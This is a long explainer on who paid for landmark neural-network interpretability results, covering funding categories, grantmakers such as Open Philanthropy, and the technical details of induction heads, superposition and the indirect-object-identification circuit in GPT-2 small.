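# Who paid for the landmark results of neural network interpretability

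## What does it mean to ask who paid for a research result?

Interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A neural network is a program that runs on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. Engineers choose the procedure but not what the network learns from it, and reading the weights tells them almost nothing about what it has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it.

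Eight groups of results from the past few years have become landmarks in the attempt to close that gap. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue a pattern it has already seen. Toy models of superposition show how a small network can store more properties than it has neurons. The indirect-object-identification circuit is the set of parts that one small language model uses to work out who received something in a sentence. Analyses of grokking explain why some networks memorise their examples first and learn the rule much later. Activation steering and representation engineering change a model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it. Sparse autoencoders break those numbers into more readable parts. Attribution graphs trace the steps from a particular prompt to the model's answer.

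Finding out who paid for each of these results is partly a matter of checking records, but the answer also depends on what "paid for" means, because money can be connected to a piece of work in several ways.

### The technical notions

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, networks that read text in short pieces and predict the next piece. For every position in the text, a transformer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. Activations change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Most of the landmark results concern activations.

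Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then transform the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the running list instead of overwriting it, so that, leaving out some rescaling, one layer comes to

new activations = old activations + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block.

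This additive structure makes the analysis tractable: a researcher can ask how much any single component contributed to the total.

Early researchers hoped that each neuron, a single unit in the network, would stand for one thing, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. The field therefore shifted to features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the activations, and a feature's strength is how far the current activations extend in that direction. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predicts whether the concept is present, and that changing that strength changes what the model does.

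A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers often check a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part, for instance by setting its output to zero, to see what it contributes. Suppose a certain head is meant to copy a name to the end of a sentence. If the model still copies the name without that head, either the explanation is wrong or another part is doing the copying instead.

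### What the money pays for

Anyone can test a chatbot's behaviour by typing questions, but looking for circuits takes more resources. Barez and colleagues count computing, researcher time, and slow, complicated experiments among the costs.

The first cost of a research result is salaries. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, a fundraising post for the grantmaker Long-Term Future Fund, equates $1 million with roughly ten person-years of work, or about $100,000 per person per year. Computing costs vary far more. A researcher can train a tiny network for a toy experiment on one machine, but decomposing the activations of a large commercial model takes a company's hardware.

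Access to models is separate from funding. Only the company that owns a closed model, and the people it gives access to, can see the model's activations. Other models are free to download, so researchers who study them benefit from a training run that someone else paid for. Counting that benefit as funding would be too broad, because OpenAI would then have paid for every study of GPT-2, which it released in 2019, including studies its staff didn't know about.

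Training and mentoring are the easiest costs to overlook, because they come before the result and benefit many projects at once. One grant can also pay for several things. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger to do interpretability research, write open course materials and run a mentorship programme. Outsiders can't work out how much of the money went into a given paper.

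Acknowledgments can be hard to interpret because scientists use the word "support" for both money and in-kind help, such as computing time, model access, office space or mentoring. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016) faced this problem in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, for which they coded thousands of cancer papers by hand. They counted an organisation as a funder only where the wording pointed to money, so they included travel grants but excluded donated material and laboratory access. The same rule suits interpretability, but in-kind support should be mentioned separately, since a loan of computing time may matter more than a stipend to a student with no hardware.

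### Direct and ultimate funders

The direct funder of a piece of work is whoever paid its salaries, grants or computing bills. The ultimate funder is whoever supplied the money that the direct funder spent. For example, most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple who give through a foundation called Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple work with Open Philanthropy to give the money away. When Open Philanthropy grants their money to a university, which then pays a doctoral student, Open Philanthropy is the direct funder, Tuna and Moskovitz are the ultimate funders, and the university administers the money.

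The funding chain is shorter inside an AI company, which pays its researchers with money from investors and customers. Any chain could be traced further back (Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, which makes its money from advertisers), but the answers soon stop being informative.

Grantmakers also give to one another, so the same dollar can be counted twice. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who gives what in the field, warns that some of its totals overlap for this reason.

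### Four categories, and a place for start-ups

A lab budget is what an AI company spends on its own research staff and computing. A philanthropic grant is money from a donor or foundation that receives no ownership share or profit in return. Academic funds are university salaries, fellowships, and grants from government science agencies or general research foundations. Nonprofit research organisations count as philanthropy to the extent that grants fund them. Manifund reports, for example, that Redwood Research has a grant of more than $70 million over two years from Open Philanthropy.

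Independent work, which people often add as the fourth category, doesn't belong in this scheme because it describes a researcher's employment rather than who paid. An independent researcher has no employer but may live on savings, a grant, or a stipend from a training programme. The Long-Term Future Fund's ten person-years per million dollars were split between career transitions and independent research, so a donor paid for a good deal of "independent" work. Open Philanthropy's public record, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), lists $14,459,002 in grants to 24 named recipients, twenty with an institution and four without. Sorting their papers by affiliation would put twenty of them under universities or institutes and four under "independent", although the same donor funded all 24. "Self-funded" is the right entry only when researchers lived on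 their own savings.

Start-ups funded by venture capital fit none of these categories well. A paper lists a start-up as an affiliation just as it lists a lab. But a small company founded to do interpretability has no large AI business to fund its research, and its investors have paid specifically for that work. They also expect a share of any profit, so their money is not philanthropy. Counting start-ups' spending as part of lab budgets would overstate how much research a few large companies paid for. The distinction is one of convenience, because some large AI companies also spend investors' money.

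Philanthropists have blurred the distinction further. The Long-Term Future Fund made some grants to for-profit companies, as its outgoing manager recalls in *Closing the LTFF*. According to Manifund, Open Philanthropy now invests in some AI companies and by default donates the shares to a malaria charity. Under the definition above, such an investment is not a grant, even when the donors keep nothing.

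### The recurring grantmakers

**Open Philanthropy** began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell. It started funding AI safety in 2015. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, but most of the landmark results date from before the change, so the papers use the old name. In the announcement of the new name, it said it had given over $4 billion across all causes on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz. Other donors contributed more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025. It is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, with about $409 million in 2025 by Manifund's estimate.

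**The Long-Term Future Fund** made much smaller grants. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking body of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. EA Funds reports that the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was therefore a little over $40,000, enough to support one person for a few months. The fund's managers chose grants part-time and worked mainly as researchers or heads of organisations elsewhere. In August 2026 they announced that they would close the fund, and EA Funds set up a Transformative AI Fund with a similar purpose.

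**The Survival and Flourishing Fund**, founded in 2019, distributes other people's money. Invited recommenders assess the applicants, and a donor then pays for the grants. For most of the fund's history that donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 round, which the organisers expected to give out $34.92 million. Moskovitz, the ultimate funder of Open Philanthropy's grants, joined as a second donor in 2026. He covered $29.03 million of that year's main round and Tallinn covered $34.10 million, according to Manifund.

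**MATS**, formerly SERI MATS, is a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. It takes in donations and uses them largely to provide researchers with mentoring and other help. Researchers who thank MATS in a paper tell the reader where the work took place, but not whose money kept the programme running.

### What acknowledgments can and cannot show

The obvious place to look for a funder is the paper itself, and a growing share of papers name one. *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (Miao, Larivière and colleagues, 2023) found funding acknowledgments in 47.7% of the papers indexed in the Web of Science database in 2009 and in 65.1% by 2018.

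Grassano and colleagues checked whether papers that name no funder had outside funding. They found a named funder in 52.1% of 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011, then wrote to authors whose papers named none. Among those who replied about a paper with no acknowledgment section, 61% said that their employer had paid for the work, 21% that it had needed no funding, and 18% that an outside funder had contributed. Among those whose paper had acknowledgments but named no funder, 14% reported outside funding. The team concluded that fewer than 3% of all the papers in the sample had left out an outside funder.

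That is reassuring, but the estimate rests on 77 replies, of which only about a dozen revealed outside money. Earlier studies that started from the funder's side found much lower rates of acknowledgment. In the table that Grassano and colleagues compiled from them, 75.2% of papers financed by Australia's medical research council acknowledged funding, as did only 52.9% of those from two Dutch climate programmes. Acknowledgment habits differ by field and period, and authors who forgot to mention a grant in their paper may forget it again when asked. If a paper acknowledges no funding, outside money is less likely but still possible.

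Databases lose more of the funding information. Kramer and de Jonge (2026), in *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, looked up 5,004 publications that came from Dutch Research Council grants. The best database, Web of Science, had some funding information for 83.1% of them. Crossref, the registry where publishers send their records, had it for 67% in 2022 and gave the council's name correctly for 53%. Software can also record funders that a study didn't have. Grassano and colleagues found a paper whose authors declared that nobody had funded the study, then listed past sponsors as possible conflicts of interest. Web of Science recorded every sponsor as a funder. For eight groups of results, one person can read all the acknowledgments, so there is no good reason to rely on such databases.

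In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined papers from ten leading AI conferences. For 2018 to 2022, they found a funder for 61% of the papers, with companies funding 10% and public or non-profit bodies 51%. At the machine-learning conferences, 53% of the papers counted as unfunded, although someone must have paid for the researchers' salaries and computing. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a lower bound and note that studies based on authors' affiliations find a larger role for industry. The difference probably arises because company employees have no grant to acknowledge. A tally based on acknowledgments alone would therefore undercount companies' spending on their own labs in particular, and overstate the share paid by philanthropy and government.

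Their data also leave out much of the relevant research. AI companies often publish on their own websites, and a good deal of interpretability research first appeared as web articles or forum posts, where no editor asks for a funding statement.

### Affiliations, grant pages and company statements

When a paper doesn't name its funder, the authors' affiliations can help identify it. If every author worked at one company and the company released the paper as its own, the company almost certainly paid. Bibliometricians disagree about whether to infer funders this way. Of the 30 earlier studies that Grassano and colleagues reviewed, eight also inferred funders from the authors' employers, and 22 used only the acknowledgments. Grassano and colleagues used only the acknowledgments too, although their own survey suggests that the employer is the best single guess when a paper names no funder.

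Affiliations can still mislead readers about who paid. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists affiliations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, start-ups, universities and MATS. Apollo Research, then a nonprofit, compiled the authors' views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation with which no author was affiliated. One author listed under Anthropic had done the work before joining the company.

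Funders' own pages are most useful for people without an employer, but they lack detail. Open Philanthropy's record of the 2022 grants gives one total for all 24 recipients, with no individual amounts and no papers. It can show that a person had money for alignment research from April 2022, but whether that money covered a particular paper some months later has to be inferred from dates and topics. A missing entry is also weak evidence that no grant was made. Manifund found that a $160 million grant, which Open Philanthropy announced under its new name in July 2026, does not appear in the funder's public database. EA Funds will leave grants out of the new fund's public list where it agrees with the recipient that the work needs privacy.

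Company statements settle who employed the researchers. They seldom extend to what a project cost.

### Four grades of evidence

These sources differ enough in strength that an attribution means little without a note of what it rests on. Four grades cover the cases.

| Grade | What it rests on | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the paper | The authors name who paid, in the paper or in the post that released it | "Support" may mean advice or computing time; the list may be incomplete |
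| Stated by the funder | A grantmaker or company declares that it paid for the work, or for that person's research at the time | Grant pages rarely tie money to a single paper |
| Inferred from the employer | Nobody states who paid, but the authors held jobs that would normally cover such work | A grant may have paid the salary; people change jobs before publication |
| Unknown | No statement, and no employer whose role is clear | Savings, a private grant and an unrecorded stipend all look alike |

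The first two are both good evidence, and they are strongest when authors and funder name each other. The third is usually right for a company team but much weaker for a university group, where the money for a professor's salary, a student's fellowship and the computing bill may come from three sources. It doesn't help with someone who had no employer. This limitation matters because neither the paper on the indirect-object-identification circuit nor the main paper on grokking names a funder.

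We grade each payment separately, so one paper can have several grades. If a company employee and two unaffiliated researchers write a paper together and acknowledge no funders, we grade the employer's payment for the employee's time as inferred, and the other two researchers' funding as unknown until we find a grant record.

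## Who paid for the work on induction heads and on superposition?

The work on induction heads and on toy models of superposition came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, about six months apart in 2022. Seven former OpenAI employees had founded the company the year before, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Anthropic was the direct funder, but the people behind it are harder to classify because its first investors included donors who also pay for AI safety grants.

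### How an induction head works

An induction head is an attention head that uses earlier text to predict the next token (a token is one of the short pieces of text that a transformer reads). If the current token, A, has appeared before, the head predicts B, the token that followed it last time. It thus completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. For example, suppose a language model is reading the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" has come up twice, followed by "Dursley" both times. When "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head predicts "Dursley".

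An induction head can't do this alone. An attention head selects which positions to read from by comparing the current position with each earlier one, and at first the position of "Dursley" holds information only about "Dursley", not about the "Mrs" before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has to add that information by copying something about each token into the position after it. The induction head, in a later layer, can then use the current "Mrs" to find the earlier position that follows a "Mrs" and copy forward the token there, which makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley". Because an induction head needs the output of an earlier head, an ordinary transformer with a single layer can't form one.

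Anthropic researchers first described the mechanism in 2021, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied tiny transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks, and worked out from the weights of a two-layer model how its heads worked together. That method was too difficult for larger models, so in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested behaviour instead, by giving a model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head passed if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made that token more likely to be predicted next. The tokens were random so that the model couldn't succeed by remembering common phrases from its training text.

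### Evidence from small and large models

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured it as

in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token.

The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a positive score means better predictions later in the text.

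The team followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. For the large models, the jump came 1–2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never formed induction heads or gained much in-context learning.

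During the jump, a model also got better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurred in the *Harry Potter* passage. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", which came after two cases of "Mrs Dursley". A mechanism that copies earlier patterns would cause that mistake.

Timing can't establish a cause, because anything else that developed in the same period would fit equally well. So the team ran two kinds of intervention. In the first, they altered the transformer so that each position carried some information about the token before it, which removed the need for a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. In the second, they ablated attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning depended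 on the induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues ran no such ablations on their large models. The computation needed to test every head grows faster than the model, so a model ten times as large needs roughly twenty times as much. For large models, the evidence is mostly the timing, along with some striking examples from the 13-billion-weight model. One head that passed the random-token test also helped to translate between English, French and German. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks, but as medium and correlational for large ones. The rival explanation they took most seriously was that larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which might form at the same moment.

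Later research makes the broad claim harder to maintain. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated induction heads and function-vector heads, whose activations encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, in 12 language models. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples, most clearly in larger models. The two sets of heads overlapped little, although heads of one kind also scored fairly high on the measure for the other.

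Their result does not directly refute Olsson and colleagues, who measured the general fall in loss over a long text rather than success at few-shot tasks. Olsson's team had also warned that their case was stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training. The newer experiments support this warning, since many function-vector heads started as induction heads and changed later. The mechanism and its importance in small models still look secure, but it now looks doubtful that it produces most in-context learning in large models, at least for few-shot tasks.

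### How a small network stores extra features

Several of the same researchers then studied neurons that respond to unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions (the separate numbers in its list of activations) by giving them partly overlapping directions. The overlap causes errors because the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of others, but features seldom interfere with each other if most are absent most of the time.

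Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks whose features they had chosen themselves. The input x is a list of n features. Each one is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to recover the original:

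h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction the network gives one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between each feature and its reconstruction, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to that feature.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, here with W = [1, −1] and no offset. If only the first feature is present, with the value 0.8, then h = 0.8 and Wᵀh = (0.8, −0.8). ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, which gives the correct answer, (0.8, 0). If only the second is present, with the value 0.6, then h = −0.6 and the network correctly returns (0, 0.6). The network fails only when both features are present. For example, the input (0.8, 0.6) gives h = 0.2, and the network returns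 (0.2, 0).

The alternative is W = [1, 0], which keeps the first feature and ignores the second. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present. If the features are equally important and there is no offset, the average error is p/3 when the network ignores one feature and p²/3 when it stores both. If each feature is present in one input out of a hundred, storing both makes the error a hundred times smaller. Without ReLU, the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

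Elhage and colleagues mapped when trained networks use superposition. They varied how often the features were present and the second feature's importance, from a tenth to ten times the first's, and trained ten networks at each setting. The networks ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both in superposition, and the switch from one solution to another was abrupt. A calculation of the exact losses showed that the best solution changes all at once, when the loss of one arrangement drops below that of another. The team call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting.

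With more features, the directions formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The team thought this geometry might be partly a quirk of the toy networks. They were more confident that superposition itself occurs in real models, but these experiments show it only in small networks with artificial data.

Anthropic paid for a clear demonstration of superposition and a theory of when it occurs, but the underlying idea had already appeared in academic research. The earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues knew of was work by Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Arora's group suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings may be a sum of separate vectors, one for each meaning. Mathematicians had also long studied how to recover a list of mostly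 zeros from a shorter list.

### What the papers record about money

Neither paper names an outside funder. The induction-heads paper has 26 authors, all listed under Anthropic's name. Catherine Olsson did most of the research, with Chris Olah as mentor. Nelson Elhage created several of the small models and the software the team used to collect data. The authors also credit most of Anthropic's technical staff with helping to develop the system for training models, and name the employees who ran the computing cluster.

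These credits show how much the result depended on a company that was training large models anyway. The large models came from a set that Anthropic staff had described in an earlier paper, so their whole training cost should not be counted as part of the induction heads study. The ablations were the most demanding measurements, but they ran as many small jobs, each on a single graphics processor, and the team could often use spare capacity for them. The paper gives no figure for the cost.

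Anthropic's role as employer is enough to infer that it paid for the induction-heads paper, and a company statement strengthens the attribution. When Anthropic announced its second round of investment, it listed the work among its research since its founding, saying that it had "begun to understand the source of pattern-matching behavior in large language models". The attribution therefore comes close to the grade "stated by the funder".

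The superposition paper has 16 authors and two affiliations, Anthropic and Harvard. Martin Wattenberg was the author at Harvard. He introduced the method for calculating exact losses for particular arrangements of weights and did the first work on the arrangement of correlated features. He and Jared Kaplan independently noticed that two features in one dimension made the simplest case to study. Harvard probably paid for his time, but the paper mentions no salary, grant or consulting arrangement, so this attribution is weaker than the one for Anthropic's staff.

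Computing can't have been a large part of the cost of the superposition results. The networks are tiny, and the authors published a notebook that reproduces some of the main diagrams. The money mostly paid for researchers' time. The induction heads and superposition results both belong under lab budget, with a probable academic contribution to the superposition work.

### Anthropic's first investors

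Anthropic did this research with investors' money, before it had released Claude. On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. The other named investors were former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave and the nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research. The company planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

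The second round was much larger, at $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led it, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Anthropic did not list Moskovitz or Schmidt among the investors this time. It announced the round in April 2022, when it had about 40 staff. The induction-heads paper had come out on 8 March, and the superposition paper followed on 14 September.

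The announcement dates don't establish that the first round paid for induction heads and the second for superposition, because a company can announce a round long after it receives the money. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, dates Bankman-Fried's investment to October 2021, five months before the induction-heads paper. It puts the amount at $500 million and says that he invested through his trading firm, Alameda Research. If the October date is right, Anthropic may already have had the money while the work on induction heads was under way.

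The first round could easily have covered the salaries without it. Even at $1 million each, 40 people would have cost $40 million a year. The computing bill is unknown, and a company doesn't keep each investor's money in a separate account, so nobody can say whose money paid for which experiment.

By September 2022, Anthropic had announced $704 million in funding from its first two rounds. Bankman-Fried supplied $500 million of that, about 71%, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other investors supplied the rest. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the first two rounds made up about 0.5% of the total.

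### Is a safety-minded investment philanthropy?

Moskovitz and Tallinn are also two of the main donors to AI safety. If their investments count as philanthropy, donors helped pay for both results. If not, both were commercial research, apart from Wattenberg's share.

The first argument for counting them is their motive. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces part of a *New York Times* article in which Moskovitz says that he and Cari Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing". The couple moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally from selling them. Anthropic had also told its first investors that it would concentrate on research. A donor who wanted to know what happens inside large models had good reason to back a company that planned to build and study them.

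However, unlike donors, investors receive part of the company. Their money went towards a business that would later sell AI products, and nothing in the announcements reserved any of it for interpretability. The 2025 transfer of shares was a donation, but it came almost four years after the purchase and doesn't make the purchase a grant. The donation is also hard to examine because the couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

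Classifying investments by motive has another problem. Bankman-Fried had backed several efforts to reduce the danger from AI (Fortune, 2025), so anyone who used this test would have to consider calling his $500 million investment philanthropy too, which few people would want to defend.

Some critics also doubt that backing Anthropic helped safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to make AI companies compete on safety. Moskovitz now says that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. This disagreement is about whether the investment did good, which doesn't determine what kind of payment it was, since grants can also do harm.

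The investors received shares, so their money counts as lab budget. But several of them had reasons to want this research that an ordinary investor would not have had. The best entry is therefore "lab budget", with a note that donors concerned about AI safety supplied some of the capital.

The donors and the company overlap in other ways. Holden Karnofsky, who founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, later joined Anthropic. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. These pledges may lead to a great deal of philanthropy, but they don't change who paid for research in 2022.

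Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake was worth billions of dollars when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The FTX exchange collapsed, and a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The administrators of the bankrupt company sold its Anthropic shares in two rounds in 2024. Huxiu puts the proceeds at about $1.336 billion, and EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* gives a similar total. Fortune gives $884 million, which may be the first round alone, and reports that the money went towards repaying FTX's customers.

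The sale made a large profit on the original $500 million, but the buyers did far better. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried began his career, and other buyers stood to share a gain of about $35 billion, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. They bought the shares two years after both papers came out, so their money did not fund this research.

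### Who checked the results

Other organisations paid to check the findings. The authors of both papers invited outside researchers to comment, and printed their replications alongside the results.

| Result | Who replicated it | Employer or status then | What they reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Adam Scherlis | Redwood Research | The pair of heads in two-layer transformers |
| Induction heads | Tom Lieberum | Master's student, University of Amsterdam | Likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo |
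| Superposition | Kshitij Sachan | Intern, Redwood Research | Basic results, phase change and one plot of the geometry |
| Superposition | Tom McGrath | DeepMind | Basic results and phase change |
| Superposition | Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing | OpenAI | Basic results, geometry and sudden jumps during training |
| Superposition | Spencer Becker-Kahn | Future of Humanity Institute; SERI MATS scholar | Some of the main graphs |
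| Superposition | Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | Independent; Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Anthropic | Several results, which they then extended |
| Superposition | Marius Hobbhahn | Doctoral student, University of Tübingen | Basic results and experiments on individual neurons |

In the most exacting test of induction heads, Scherlis replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's usefulness remained. The previous-token head kept 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The textbook description therefore captures most of what the induction head does, but leaves about a quarter unexplained even in a two-layer model.

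The superposition replicators confirmed the main results and found new complications. Sachan found that the phase diagrams look quite different with activation functions other than ReLU. McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly and found another solution, in which the network represents both features in nearly the same direction and can't distinguish them. This solution appears when both features are important and often present.

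The replicators of the superposition results worked from an early draft and wrote their own code, so a shared programming mistake is unlikely. But they were not a random sample. The authors had already discussed preliminary results with the people they invited, and someone whose replication had failed might not have sent in a comment. One replicator, Schiefer, was also an author of the original paper. Other invited comments went beyond replication, including one from three researchers at the start-up Conjecture, who had begun trying to recover features from superposition with a sparse autoencoder.

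The employers in the table include two of Anthropic's competitors, a grant-funded nonprofit (Redwood) and several academic institutions. Employers probably paid for the work done by people with jobs. Jermyn described himself as independent, so his funding is unknown, as is the students'. Lieberum thanked EleutherAI for computing time, the only outside support that any of the replicators mentions.

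This checking was cheap compared with the original study of large language models. Anyone with modest hardware could rebuild the toy networks, and Lieberum could look for induction heads in finished models that were free to download. None of the printed replications tested whether in-context learning and induction heads appear together during the training of a large model, which would have required copies of the model saved early in its training.

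## Who paid for the indirect-object-identification circuit?

Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, also donated most of the income of Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021. A team there studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI had released to the public, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the correct answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads. Earlier researchers had mostly explained simple behaviours in small models, or described complicated ones in larger models only roughly. The team knew of no larger attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish.

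### From two names to one

Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, the person who receives something. A simple rule for finding her name is to list the names so far, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

To test whether GPT-2 small can do this, the team filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. That doesn't mean it nearly always predicted the right name, which got an average probability of 49%, because other words were possible too. The team therefore concentrated on the choice between the two names:

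logit difference = score for "Mary" − score for "John"

The model converts the scores, called logits, into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all. The process starts at the second "John". Three duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Four induction heads, with the help of two previous-token heads, provide much the same signal by a different route. (Induction heads normally help to continue a repeated pattern, so the team was surprised to find them doing this.)

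Four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject, then carry the information to the end of the sentence. There it reduces the attention that three name-mover heads give to "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy her name to the output. Two negative name-mover heads do the opposite, lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads limit the model's losses when it is wrong.

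The S-inhibition heads transmit two clues: which name to avoid and where it first appeared. To separate them, the team replaced the heads' output with output from sentences in which one or both clues were different. A simple formula fitted the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position clue + 0.99 × name clue

Each clue counts as 1 when correct and −1 when it points to the wrong person, and the name clue counts as 0 when it concerns an unrelated name. The position clue matters more than twice as much as the name clue. When both clues were reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary" before.

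The most surprising result was that ablating all three name-mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team named the eight most influential of these backup name-mover heads. Four already behaved much like name movers, while the others were more varied, and one of them mainly copied the subject. The team suspects that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. Backup heads make ablation a less reliable test.

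Those seven classes make up the 26 heads. The ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS abstracts of *Interpretability in the Wild* both give 28 heads, also in seven classes.

### Path patching and its academic origins

The team found the circuit by starting at the output and working backwards, asking at each stage which earlier heads influenced the ones they had already found. The difficulty is that a head can affect the output both directly and through other heads. Path patching, the technique they introduced, isolates one route at a time. To test the route from an S-inhibition head to the name movers, for example, a researcher would proceed as follows:

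1. Run the model on the original sentence, then on a version with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. Save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the S-inhibition head its output from the altered version. Hold every other head at its original output, and record what would reach the name movers.
3. Run the original sentence once more and change only what reaches the name movers. Let everything after them respond, and measure the logit difference.

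If the logit difference drops sharply, the route matters. Holding the other heads fixed in the second step prevents the change from reaching the name movers by another route.

Wang and colleagues describe path patching as a generalisation of causal mediation analysis. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, had applied that method to language models in 2020. The method comes from research on causes and effects in fields such as medicine. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, a change to the text takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

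One of their examples begins "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3% and "she" about 22%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text but set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at the value it had with "nurse".

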